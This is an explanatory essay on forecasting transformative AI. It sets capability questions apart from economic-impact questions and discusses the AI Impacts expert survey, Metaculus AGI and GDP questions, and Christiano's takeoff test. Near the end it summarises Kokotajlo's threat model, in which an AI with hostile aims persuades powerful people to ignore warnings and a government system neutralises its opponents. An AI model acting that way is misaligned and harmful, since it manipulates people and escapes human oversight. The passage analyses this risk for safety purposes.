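# Paired capability and impact questions for tracking transformative AI

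## Why capability and economic impact need separate questions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of it draw on tests and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and on statistics about growth, productivity, wages and employment. Changes in capability and changes in the economy can occur years apart, so forecasters use paired questions to track them separately. They give one probability that AI will reach some ability and another that a matching change in use, output or jobs will occur. Each question is resolved using its own evidence.

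*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives a simple example of the confusion that paired questions can clear up. A researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting a technical achievement and the economist a change in the labour market. This mismatch tends to follow professional lines, since computer scientists usually forecast the technology and economists usually forecast the economy. It doesn't explain all disagreement, however, as Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, using the same data and definitions, often reach very different conclusions.

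Economic forecasts can also include an unstated capability forecast. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) complains that most academic estimates of AI's economic effect assume that AI will not improve. He cites Daron Acemoglu's figure of 0.06% a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's of 1% a year, both of which extrapolate from existing systems. By contrast, he cites a model from the research group Epoch AI in which full automation arrives in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the gap comes from economics and how much from assumptions about AI capability.

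### Definitions by effect and by ability

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" by its effect, roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition sets no test that a system must pass, and it can include AI that lacks most human abilities but greatly speeds up science or surveillance, for example. Karnofsky meant it to be less restrictive than AGI for that reason.

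Karnofsky then gave a more detailed definition, part of which concerns what AI is able to do. AI would qualify if it could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages. Such a system could exist without employers using it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. He thought anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first, which is a forecast of AI's effects based on its abilities.

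The date of transformative AI's arrival is also ambiguous. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker he was writing for, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. It later explained that the impact need not have happened by then. Developments in AI might only have "locked in" the change, much as the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been all but certain by 1810, with most of it still to come. On that reading, transformative AI could arrive in a year of ordinary economic growth. The idea makes sense, but it is a poor basis for an economic question because no statistical office measures whether a future impact is locked in.

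Economists have used different growth thresholds to define transformative economic impact. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at growth in total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital, of at least three to five times historical averages, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025). An earlier draft by the same economists, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), mentions a much higher threshold that some observers use, which is real output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the industrial-era average. An economy growing at 10% a year would fall short of the 30% threshold but might still meet the productivity threshold.

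Definitions based on ability avoid this problem but have others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, weight each at 10%, and adapt tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They describe their subject as human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and warn that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Predicting when AI will affect the labour market therefore requires a separate forecast from predicting when a model will reach 100% on these cognitive tests.

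### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues split the path from laboratory to economy into three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability, before broad social effects appear. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

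The first stage, capability, is hard to observe. Benchmarks can establish performance on narrow tasks, but the broad real-world abilities that people worry about most may be hard to test in a laboratory, and a company may keep a system private for legal or strategic reasons. A public capability question therefore usually tracks when a capability is first demonstrated, which may be some time after it exists.

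It is unclear how long the gaps between stages will last. Factory electrification suggests decades, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI could shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. The stages are useful for sorting forecasts however long the gaps are. In policy wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

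Cunningham uses a more detailed sequence of five kinds of data: capabilities, uplift (the effect of AI on its users' productivity), adoption, usage, and economic effects such as changes in hiring and wages. Uplift is hard to place in a three-stage scheme because a trial that times workers with and without an AI tool provides more evidence about work than a benchmark does, but doesn't measure national productivity.

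### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecast becomes checkable when someone turns it into a forecasting question, which is a question about the future with rules, set in advance, for settling it. These rules are the *resolution criteria*, and they include the source that will supply the answer. The *resolution date* is when the question settles. The *Question Template* from the forecasting website Metaculus also has places for background, a backup source, fine print, and a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast.

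Loose wording can ruin a question that looks clear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For a driverless-taxi company, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart. "Will AI transform accounting?" is ambiguous in the same way, on a larger scale. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Five years later, the bet needed an arbiter to decide what counted as a restaurant and as regularly selling.

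A question with precise criteria can still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question about a North Korean missile launch that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch happened, but the confirmation never came, so the question resolved "no". AI questions run the same risk whenever they use a benchmark as a proxy for a skill or a growth figure as a proxy for the effect of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a systematic version of this problem. They argue that verifiable criteria for AGI necessarily narrow the target and that narrower targets are easier to hit, which probably biases forecasting platforms towards earlier dates. Metaculus asks its reviewers to check that a headline question makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than its criteria. This helps readers understand the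 question but doesn't improve the proxy.

### Capability, uptake and impact questions

Three kinds of question correspond roughly to the three stages. Bookkeeping in the United States will serve as an invented example.

- A **capability question** is about what an AI system can demonstrably do, whoever uses it. *Before 1 January 2029, will any AI system prepare correct monthly accounts, unaided, for at least 90 of 100 US small businesses in a test that an independent accountancy body runs?*
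- An **uptake question** is about how much people use AI or pay for it. *Will at least half of US accounting firms report in a 2030 government survey that they use AI to prepare accounts?*
- An **impact question** is about an economic result. *Will official statistics show at least 25% fewer bookkeeping clerks in the United States in May 2032 than in May 2028?*

The impact question does not mention AI, and real impact questions often do not either. Cunningham points to a forecasting question on the labour force participation rate of Americans aged 25 to 54, which would be resolved in the same way if AI did not exist. Omitting AI makes such questions easy to resolve and leaves the cause of the result to be worked out later.

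Any capability question and any impact question will make a pair of sorts. A sound pair has to meet four conditions.

The capability and impact questions should cover the same tasks and region. The test above uses US business records, and the employment count covers the US workers who handle them. A mathematics benchmark would be a poor match for world economic growth, since most of the world economy is not mathematics. It also helps to fix the list of tasks as of a particular date, as Karnofsky did with the jobs of 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the set of human tasks changes as the economy does, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800.

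Separate capability and impact questions can use different resolution sources. If an AI developer's announcements settled both, one exaggeration could produce two false results. An accountancy body and a statistical office are unlikely to make the same mistake.

The impact question needs a later end date than the capability question. If both bookkeeping questions ended on 31 December 2028 and a system passed the test that November, the impact question would almost certainly resolve "no", because firms would have had only a few weeks to respond. Several impact dates are better than one because they let a forecaster estimate the *lag*, the time from the demonstration of a capability until uptake or impact reaches a stated level.

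Capability and impact questions should each be defined without reference to the other. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that the definition of AGI should depend on a system's potential, not its deployment. Being *capable* of substituting for labour is a fact about the system, while how much labour it actually replaces also depends on law, ethics and social acceptance. The paper applies this point to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like this measure but worry that realising economic value implies deployment.

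The last condition also has a logical basis. If the capability question could resolve "yes" only after AI had replaced a quarter of bookkeepers, the two questions could never show capability without impact, and the lag would be zero by construction. If the impact question counted only job losses caused by systems that had passed the capability test, the questions could never show impact without capability, a result that could otherwise reveal that the test was too narrow.

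Even with a sound pair of questions, separate probabilities for capability and impact don't determine how likely the two are to occur together. If forecasters give the capability a 60% chance and the impact a 20% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 20%, and the chance of capability without impact anything from 40% to 60%. Forecasters can remove this ambiguity by adding a conditional forecast, the probability of the impact given that the capability question resolves "yes". If that probability is 25%, the chance of both is 15%, of capability alone 45%, of impact alone 5%, and of neither 35%.

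### The four possible results

| Capability | Impact | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The ability exists and the economic change occurred | That AI caused the change |
| No | No | AI missed the test's threshold and the economy missed its own | That AI is weak, or has had no effect |
| Yes | No | The ability did not bring the stated change by the stated date | Whether the effect is late or small, or the test was poor |
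| No | Yes | The change did not depend on passing this test | Whether AI was the cause |

Even if both questions resolve "yes", AI may not have caused the economic change. Bookkeeping jobs could fall by a quarter because firms moved the work abroad or bought better conventional software. The order of events provides some evidence about the cause. If the decline began two years before any AI system passed the test, that capability cannot explain the early part of it.

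A "no" on both questions is the least informative result, although it still counts against anyone who gave either question a high probability. It doesn't show how close the system came to passing. A system that handled 89 of the 100 businesses failed the test, but it would be wrong to describe it as unable to keep books. Question writers can make the result more informative by recording the score as well as the verdict.

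Capability without impact is the result most open to misuse, since people who think AI is overrated and people who think its effects are imminent can both cite it as support. It may mean that impact lags behind capability. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence. It also describes a model in which managers are slow to redesign workflows, so firms underuse the new capability at first. Another possibility is that the effect is real but small, perhaps because preparing accounts takes up little of a clerk's week or because cheaper accounts bring in more clients. The test may also have been poor, using tidy records that don't resemble the disorganised receipts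 a client might bring in.

Asking about uptake helps to separate these explanations. If few firms use the system, a lag is the natural first guess, though firms may also stay away because the system is less useful than the capability test suggested. If most firms use it and employment has not changed, a small effect becomes more likely, but a lag is still possible because firms can buy a tool long before they reorganise around it. The economic measure may also be flawed. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services, so unchanged GDP growth is weak evidence that AI has brought no benefits.

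When AI has an economic impact without passing a capability test, this often suggests that the test was too narrow or too demanding. An AI system might fail to prepare complete monthly accounts but still enter invoices so cheaply that firms need fewer clerks. The same could happen with general measures of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, and a system with a similar profile could change a good deal of paid work while scoring far below 100%.

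Labour productivity can rise without AI. A RAND paper on productivity divides its growth into improvements in labour quality, capital deepening (more equipment per worker) and total factor productivity, so a better-educated workforce or a wave of ordinary investment could raise it. Employers may also stop hiring bookkeepers because they expect an AI system that nobody has yet demonstrated. In that case AI would have affected the labour market before the capability existed, and a low figure on the uptake question would be the first sign of this.

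## The survey of AI researchers: machine intelligence and full automation of labour

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks AI researchers when machines will be able to beat people at every task, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. The 2023 respondents, taken together, gave even odds to the first by 2047 and to the second by 2116. Because the survey told them to ignore adoption in both cases, the later date is not a forecast of deployment, and the 69-year gap does not measure how long the economy would take to catch up with capability.

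### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results first appeared in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 survey.

For the 2023 wave, the team emailed every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). The 2022 wave had 738 respondents from two of those venues, and the 2016 wave had 352. In 2023 the team offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to answer. It also looked up public details of people who had not replied,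 and found that industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were less common among respondents, but it found no sign of a bias large enough to change the main results.

The sample is good evidence of what AI researchers believed in October 2023, but weaker evidence of what will happen, because the respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting and their answers are now dated. AI Impacts has since released a fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which it ran in 2024 and whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) but had still underestimated the pace of progress.

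The choice of respondents also matters. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a different group, mostly people early in their AI careers, answered a question with the same definition of machine intelligence, and half of them expected it by 2030.

### The two definitions

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows the wording respondents saw, and the 2023 survey kept both definitions.

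**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The definition of **full automation of labour** builds on one for single occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire repeats the exclusion for jury service and the instruction about feasibility. Full automation arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for every occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

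Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, but that is their only economic condition. Neither requires anyone to lose a job or any firm to buy a machine. In the occupations block, just before the full-automation question, respondents name a job that will be among the last to become automatable, with another reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Full automation is, if anything, the easier condition to meet, because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built", whereas HLMI has to exist. And if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do, because an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task. A consistent forecaster should therefore give full automation at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year, and a date no later. Grace and colleagues similarly write that HLMI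 seems either to imply full automation or to suggest that it is close.

### The dates

The respondents' answers ran the other way in every published wave.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
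| Gap at 10% | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

(The journal version also gives the 2016 date for full automation as 2136, which would make that gap 75 years.)

No respondent in these figures answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2023 the survey randomly assigned some respondents to the HLMI question (1,714 usable answers) and others to the full automation question (774). Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold much the same views on average, so the 69-year gap must come almost entirely from the difference between the questions.

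Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. These 50% dates are therefore not the middle respondent's answers, although writers often call them medians. The method gives a lot of influence to people who think an event is very remote. If 30% of respondents thought full automation would never happen, the average could reach 50% only once the other 70% put the chance at about 71%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

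Those choices matter more for the later date. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and for full automation the furthest was 50 years from 2023, or 2073. For that half, 2116 is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, 43 years beyond the last year they were asked about. The 2047 date for HLMI falls well within the range of the questions.

### How full automation came to stand for deployment

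Full automation, as the questionnaire defines it, does not require deployment. Sarma and colleagues misread this in the summary of their RAND report, where they write that the survey's full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If they were right, HLMI would fall in the first of their three stages and full automation in a later one, and the survey would contain a forecast of the lag between them.

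The rest of their report treats the same numbers differently. A footnote to the summary cites the 69 years as an example of how much estimates vary by definition, and a later chapter presents them as a framing effect, which is closer to what Grace and colleagues say. But that chapter gives the wrong wording for HLMI, describing it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a phrase from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The gap is puzzling under the actual wording, but the wrong wording makes it look unremarkable, because matching a typical human in most professions is obviously easier than outperforming humans in all occupations.

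Someone who mistakenly believed that AI researchers expected a 69-year delay between machines outperforming people at everything and machines taking over people's jobs might reasonably conclude that labour policy can wait. The researchers did not forecast such a delay, and subtracting one median date from another would not produce such a forecast.

The table gives some reason to doubt that the gap arose mainly because respondents ignored the instruction and forecast deployment. Some may have answered the label instead of the definition, since "full automation of labour" does sound like an event in the economy. But counted from 2023, full automation was 14 years away at the 10% level and HLMI was 4, a ratio of 3.5. At the 50% level the figures were 93 and 24 years, a ratio of 3.9. The 2022 ratios were also close to 4. Asking about occupations therefore seems to have lengthened the forecast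 by a similar factor at both levels. If respondents had started from a date for the capability and added a period for adoption, the gap in years would have been closer to constant, unless they also thought that adoption would be much slower if the capability arrived late.

The questionnaire invited respondents to comment on how they had interpreted each question, and those comments would be a better test. If many respondents wrote about regulation, unions or slow-moving employers, the label had misled them. Even then, the 2116 date would mix capability and deployment forecasts in unknown proportions, so nobody could use it to calculate the lag between the two.

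### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say plainly that they don't know what accounts for the difference. They suggest several possibilities, which make different predictions.

Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. They may think of a task as something short and self-contained, like transcribing a recording, and of a surgeon's job as involving years of judgement and responsibility for patients. If so, they should give later dates for single occupations as well as for all occupations together, and to some extent they do. The 2023 respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable before HLMI, but surgeons and AI researchers after it. Taken literally, these forecasts imply a period when machines outperform people at every task but still can't do a surgeon's job. This explanation also implies that the gap would shrink if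 the HLMI question stated that "every task" includes doing a whole job from start to finish.

Question order is another possible explanation for the gap. Before people received the full-automation question, they gave dates for four occupations and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which directs attention to the hardest cases. In 2023 the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences, so many AI researchers named jobs similar to their own. People who received the HLMI question were not asked about occupations first. If order is responsible, asking about full automation before the occupations should produce earlier dates for it, and asking about the occupations before HLMI should produce later dates for HLMI.

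The changes between waves are weak evidence of this. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the trimmed mean of the 50% estimates for the last occupation fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023. The estimate for full automation fell by about 38 years, and the one for HLMI by only 12. Respondents may have been anchoring on the last job they had named. But the estimates for the last occupation and full automation would move together anyway among people thinking clearly, because full automation can't happen before the last occupation becomes automatable.

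Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about full automation could allow for wars, economic collapse or a halt to research, which would make their dates later. Adding the assumption to the full automation question would show how much it matters. It seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, since respondents would have to think that a severe and lasting disruption was quite probable.

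The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the wording, the preceding questions and the assumption all change together. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply by varying one of the three at a time. Asking the same people both questions would also help. They might notice the conflict and revise one of their dates, and it would be informative to see which one they changed.

Other results from this survey make a large framing effect plausible. For all timing questions, half the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance of the event within fixed periods. The definition of HLMI was identical in both formats, but the 50% date was 17 years away in the first and 34 years away in the second. This difference can't explain the gap between HLMI and full automation, because both results combine the two formats in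 roughly equal shares. But it shows that changing only the question format can double the forecast time to an event. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the inconsistency of experts' answers across framings first among the survey's limitations.

Another result suggests that the earlier date better reflects what respondents believed. The team asked how long people had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The comparison is rough because a respondent's area might be a single skill such as speech recognition, and human-level performance in most areas would not amount to human-level performance at everything. Still, few respondents seem to have thought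 that their own area was most of a century away from human-level performance.

### The question that does ask about a lag

Another part of the survey does connect a capability to its effects. Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, "e.g. by a factor of ten", within two years and within thirty years of HLMI's arrival.

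The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. Both periods are counted from the arrival of HLMI, so the forecast doesn't include uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive. A respondent who gave both median answers would put a 20% chance on a speed-up within two years, 60% on one between two and thirty years, and 20% on one that came later or never. That respondent would reach even odds somewhere between two and thirty years, but the survey didn't ask about an intermediate period that could narrow the range. Even thirty years is less than half of the 69 years that the deployment reading would suggest.

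The medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so researchers expected the capability sooner but apparently did not change their views on how quickly its effects would follow. A single question about the date of transformative AI would have combined the two. The stability may be partly an artefact, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median of 20% can stay the same even when many answers on either side of it change.

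A companion question asks about a further capability, machines *vastly* better than humans at all professions. The 2023 medians were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, lower than those for a great acceleration in technology. This suggests that many respondents did not think such an acceleration required vastly superhuman AI.

The question about technological improvement has serious weaknesses as an impact question. No statistical office publishes a rate of global technological improvement, and the factor of ten is only an example, so two people could agree on everything that had happened and still disagree about whether the answer was yes. They would also have to judge whether the improvement came "as a result of machine intelligence". The starting point is also hard to establish, because HLMI covers every task and the survey specifies no test for it. Faster technological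 improvement does not translate directly into output or employment either. New designs for drugs or batteries could arrive ten times as fast and then wait years for clinical trials and factories, and the survey has no question about how long that would take.

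## AGI dates and world economic growth as forecasting questions

The AI researchers' dates are for machine capabilities, and their one question about effects concerns technology, not economic output. Users of Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, have been forecasting world output since 2018, alongside the arrival of AGI. Their median date is November 2030 for "general AI" and January 2055 for the first year of 30% world growth. These dates are about 24 years apart, but forecasters who answered a direct question about the lag put it at about four years.

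### What would count as general AI

Metaculus has two AGI date questions, one with easier tests than the other. Anthony (2020) set the easier tests in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, they include solving the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. There is also a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns. A single system must pass all the tests and be able to explain how it works.

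The harder question has four tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for its own prediction market:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- an average of 90% on a large question-and-answer benchmark, with at least 75% in every subject
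- 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer to each

Again, one system must do everything. The question can be settled by a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The second option is a weakness because it could let a company with a commercial interest decide the result.

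None of the tests measures cost or use. A laboratory could pass with one very expensive robot and one toy car, so this definition of "general AI" is far less demanding than the survey's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date may also depend on details that matter little to the economy. A system that could do most office work would fail if it couldn't assemble the car, and developers have little reason to test their best models on an old video game.

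In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for general AI was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

Both medians have moved a long way. The median for general AI was 2062 in 2020 and 2042 about two years later, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In early 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, but by that October it was June 2033. The median for the weak version was once January 2026, and that month passed with the question still open. A median leaves even odds of a later date, so this alone doesn't mean the forecast failed.

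### Output thresholds and Christiano's doubling test

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters give a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the 15 years after human-level AI is developed.

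A related question, with no AI condition, asks when world real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The 114 forecasters' median is January 2055, and the middle half of their forecast runs from December 2035 to 2123. Comparing output with its previous peak rather than the year before stops a recovery from counting. If a war cut output by a quarter and it then recovered, the economy would grow by a third without passing its earlier peak.

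Other growth questions come from a debate about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by length, from minutes to centuries, but it was unclear what marked the end of one. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, which AI Impacts quotes. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

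Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which, despite its name, means that AI changes the economy sooner than in a fast one. He argued that extremely powerful AI would make output grow much faster, and that growth was a good indicator of its other effects, including military ones. Weaker AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year but not 100% would come first, and he thought the gap between the two would probably last years. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

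Metaculus opened a question on the test 33 days after the essay came out. In Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), 221 forecasters put the chance of the four-year doubling coming first at 57%. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also precede a two-year one. In Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters put the chance of that at 61%.

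Comparing these questions with the 30% threshold requires converting doubling times into growth rates. Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, and output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Time for output to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
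| 23.4 years | 3% |

A four-year doubling of output does not imply a year of 30% growth, or vice versa. Four years of 19% growth would double output without any year reaching 30%. A single year of 30% growth would be part of a four-year doubling only if growth in the other three years averaged at least about 15.4%.

The 57% is easy to misread as the chance of explosive growth. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) asked whether a four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A four-year doubling before 2050 *and* before any one-year doubling can't be more likely than a four-year doubling before 2050. Many forecasters may therefore have treated Christiano's test as conditional, estimating which doubling would come first if growth did explode. The two groups of forecasters may also disagree about how likely explosive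 growth is.

### The lag by subtraction and by direct question

The most direct forecast of the lag between AGI and faster economic growth is Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), which asks how long after AGI world output will first be 25% higher than in any previous year. The median of 63 forecasters was 3.96 years. The middle half of the forecast ran from 1.9 years before AGI to 14.8 years after it, so forecasters saw a real chance that weaker AI or something else would accelerate the economy first.

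The slightly lower threshold cannot explain much of the difference between four years and 24. A better explanation is that the 2055 date reflects everything that might prevent 30% growth, including the possibility that no technology ever produces it. Someone who expected AGI in 2030, and gave a 49% chance to 30% growth in 2034 and a 51% chance to its never happening, would have a median date for that growth of "never". The lag would still be only four years in every future where the growth occurred. The forecasters also differ, and they may have different AI in mind, since a person asked about "AGI" may imagine something more capable than a system that can build a model car.

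The two kinds of question do support a weaker conclusion, that general AI could arrive without an immediate large effect on world economic growth. In Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030*, 36 forecasters gave a median of 4.39% and a 25% chance of growth above about 6%. The general AI forecast gives even odds of arrival by 8 November 2030. Anyone who held both views would have to give at least a 25% chance that general AI exists by then and world growth in 2030 is about 6% or less, however the two events are related. The forecasts don't show how long such a delay between capability and impact would last.

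Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. In one of them, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024), the median forecast for average annual world growth fell from 9.45% in mid-2025 to 7.41% a year later. The later figure can fit the four-year lag, because four years of 3% growth and one of 25% average about 7%. The question has only about 35 forecasters, so the fall could reflect a few people joining or changing their minds. Or forecasters may have come to expect less from a system that merely passes the tests.

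The employment forecasts are more dramatic. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment* (2024), the median forecast for the share of the US population in work was 37.5%, and by mid-2026 it was 39.7%, compared with a low of 51.3% during the COVID-19 pandemic. On a question without the AGI condition, Metaculus (2024) forecasters gave an 8% chance of the share falling below that low by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the condition and the later date, so it would be wrong to quote 39.7% as an unconditional forecast of US employment.

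The post-AGI questions also have an awkward deadline. They resolve on 1 January 2036, so the fifth anniversary of AGI will come before then only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If AGI means the general AI system described above, the forecast probability of that is close to 50%. The questions would need a later deadline to cover the cases where AGI arrives after 2030.

In *What will be the real world GDP*, Matthew Barnett asked how large the world economy will be in the year someone deploys AGI. In 2024 the median forecast was about $165 trillion, with a 25% chance of more than $410 trillion. At 3% growth, the economy would take about 31 years to get from the first figure to the second. Forecasters at the high end must have expected either that AGI would arrive late or that the economy would boom before it, but we can't tell which without a date for AGI.

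### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Christiano treated growth as an indicator of AI's other effects. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that it is a poor indicator for anyone concerned with catastrophic risk.

1. What matters for safety is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come when a developer deploys a dangerous system, or even years before the system exists.
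2. Faster world growth would be an effect of AI capabilities, since little else could plausibly cause it within twenty years. It would follow the relevant capabilities after some delay.
3. An AI-induced point of no return would also follow certain capabilities after some delay.
4. The capabilities might differ, and so might the delays. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that both match.
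5. There are many ways for the point of no return to come first, so it is reasonably likely to do so.

Most of the essay's detail supports the last step. Accelerating the whole economy may require AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day could be enough to steer a political faction. New products need testing and factories, and established firms and regulators can slow them down. Governments in a cold war might hoard their best AI rather than sell it. An AI with hostile aims might not need an army, only the ability to persuade powerful people to keep ignoring those who warn about it. Kokotajlo thought that would be much easier than transforming the world economy.

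He accepted that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. In a comment, he defined "noticeably" faster growth as 9% or more a year. Growth of 9% a year doubles output in about eight years and is well below the rates in Christiano's main test.

Kokotajlo also described two futures in which Christiano's test would misclassify the speed of takeoff. In one, profitable but weaker AI gives people years of warning, but products spread so slowly that growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. The test would classify this as a fast takeoff. In the other, a government suddenly builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test would classify the takeoff as slow.

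### The replies

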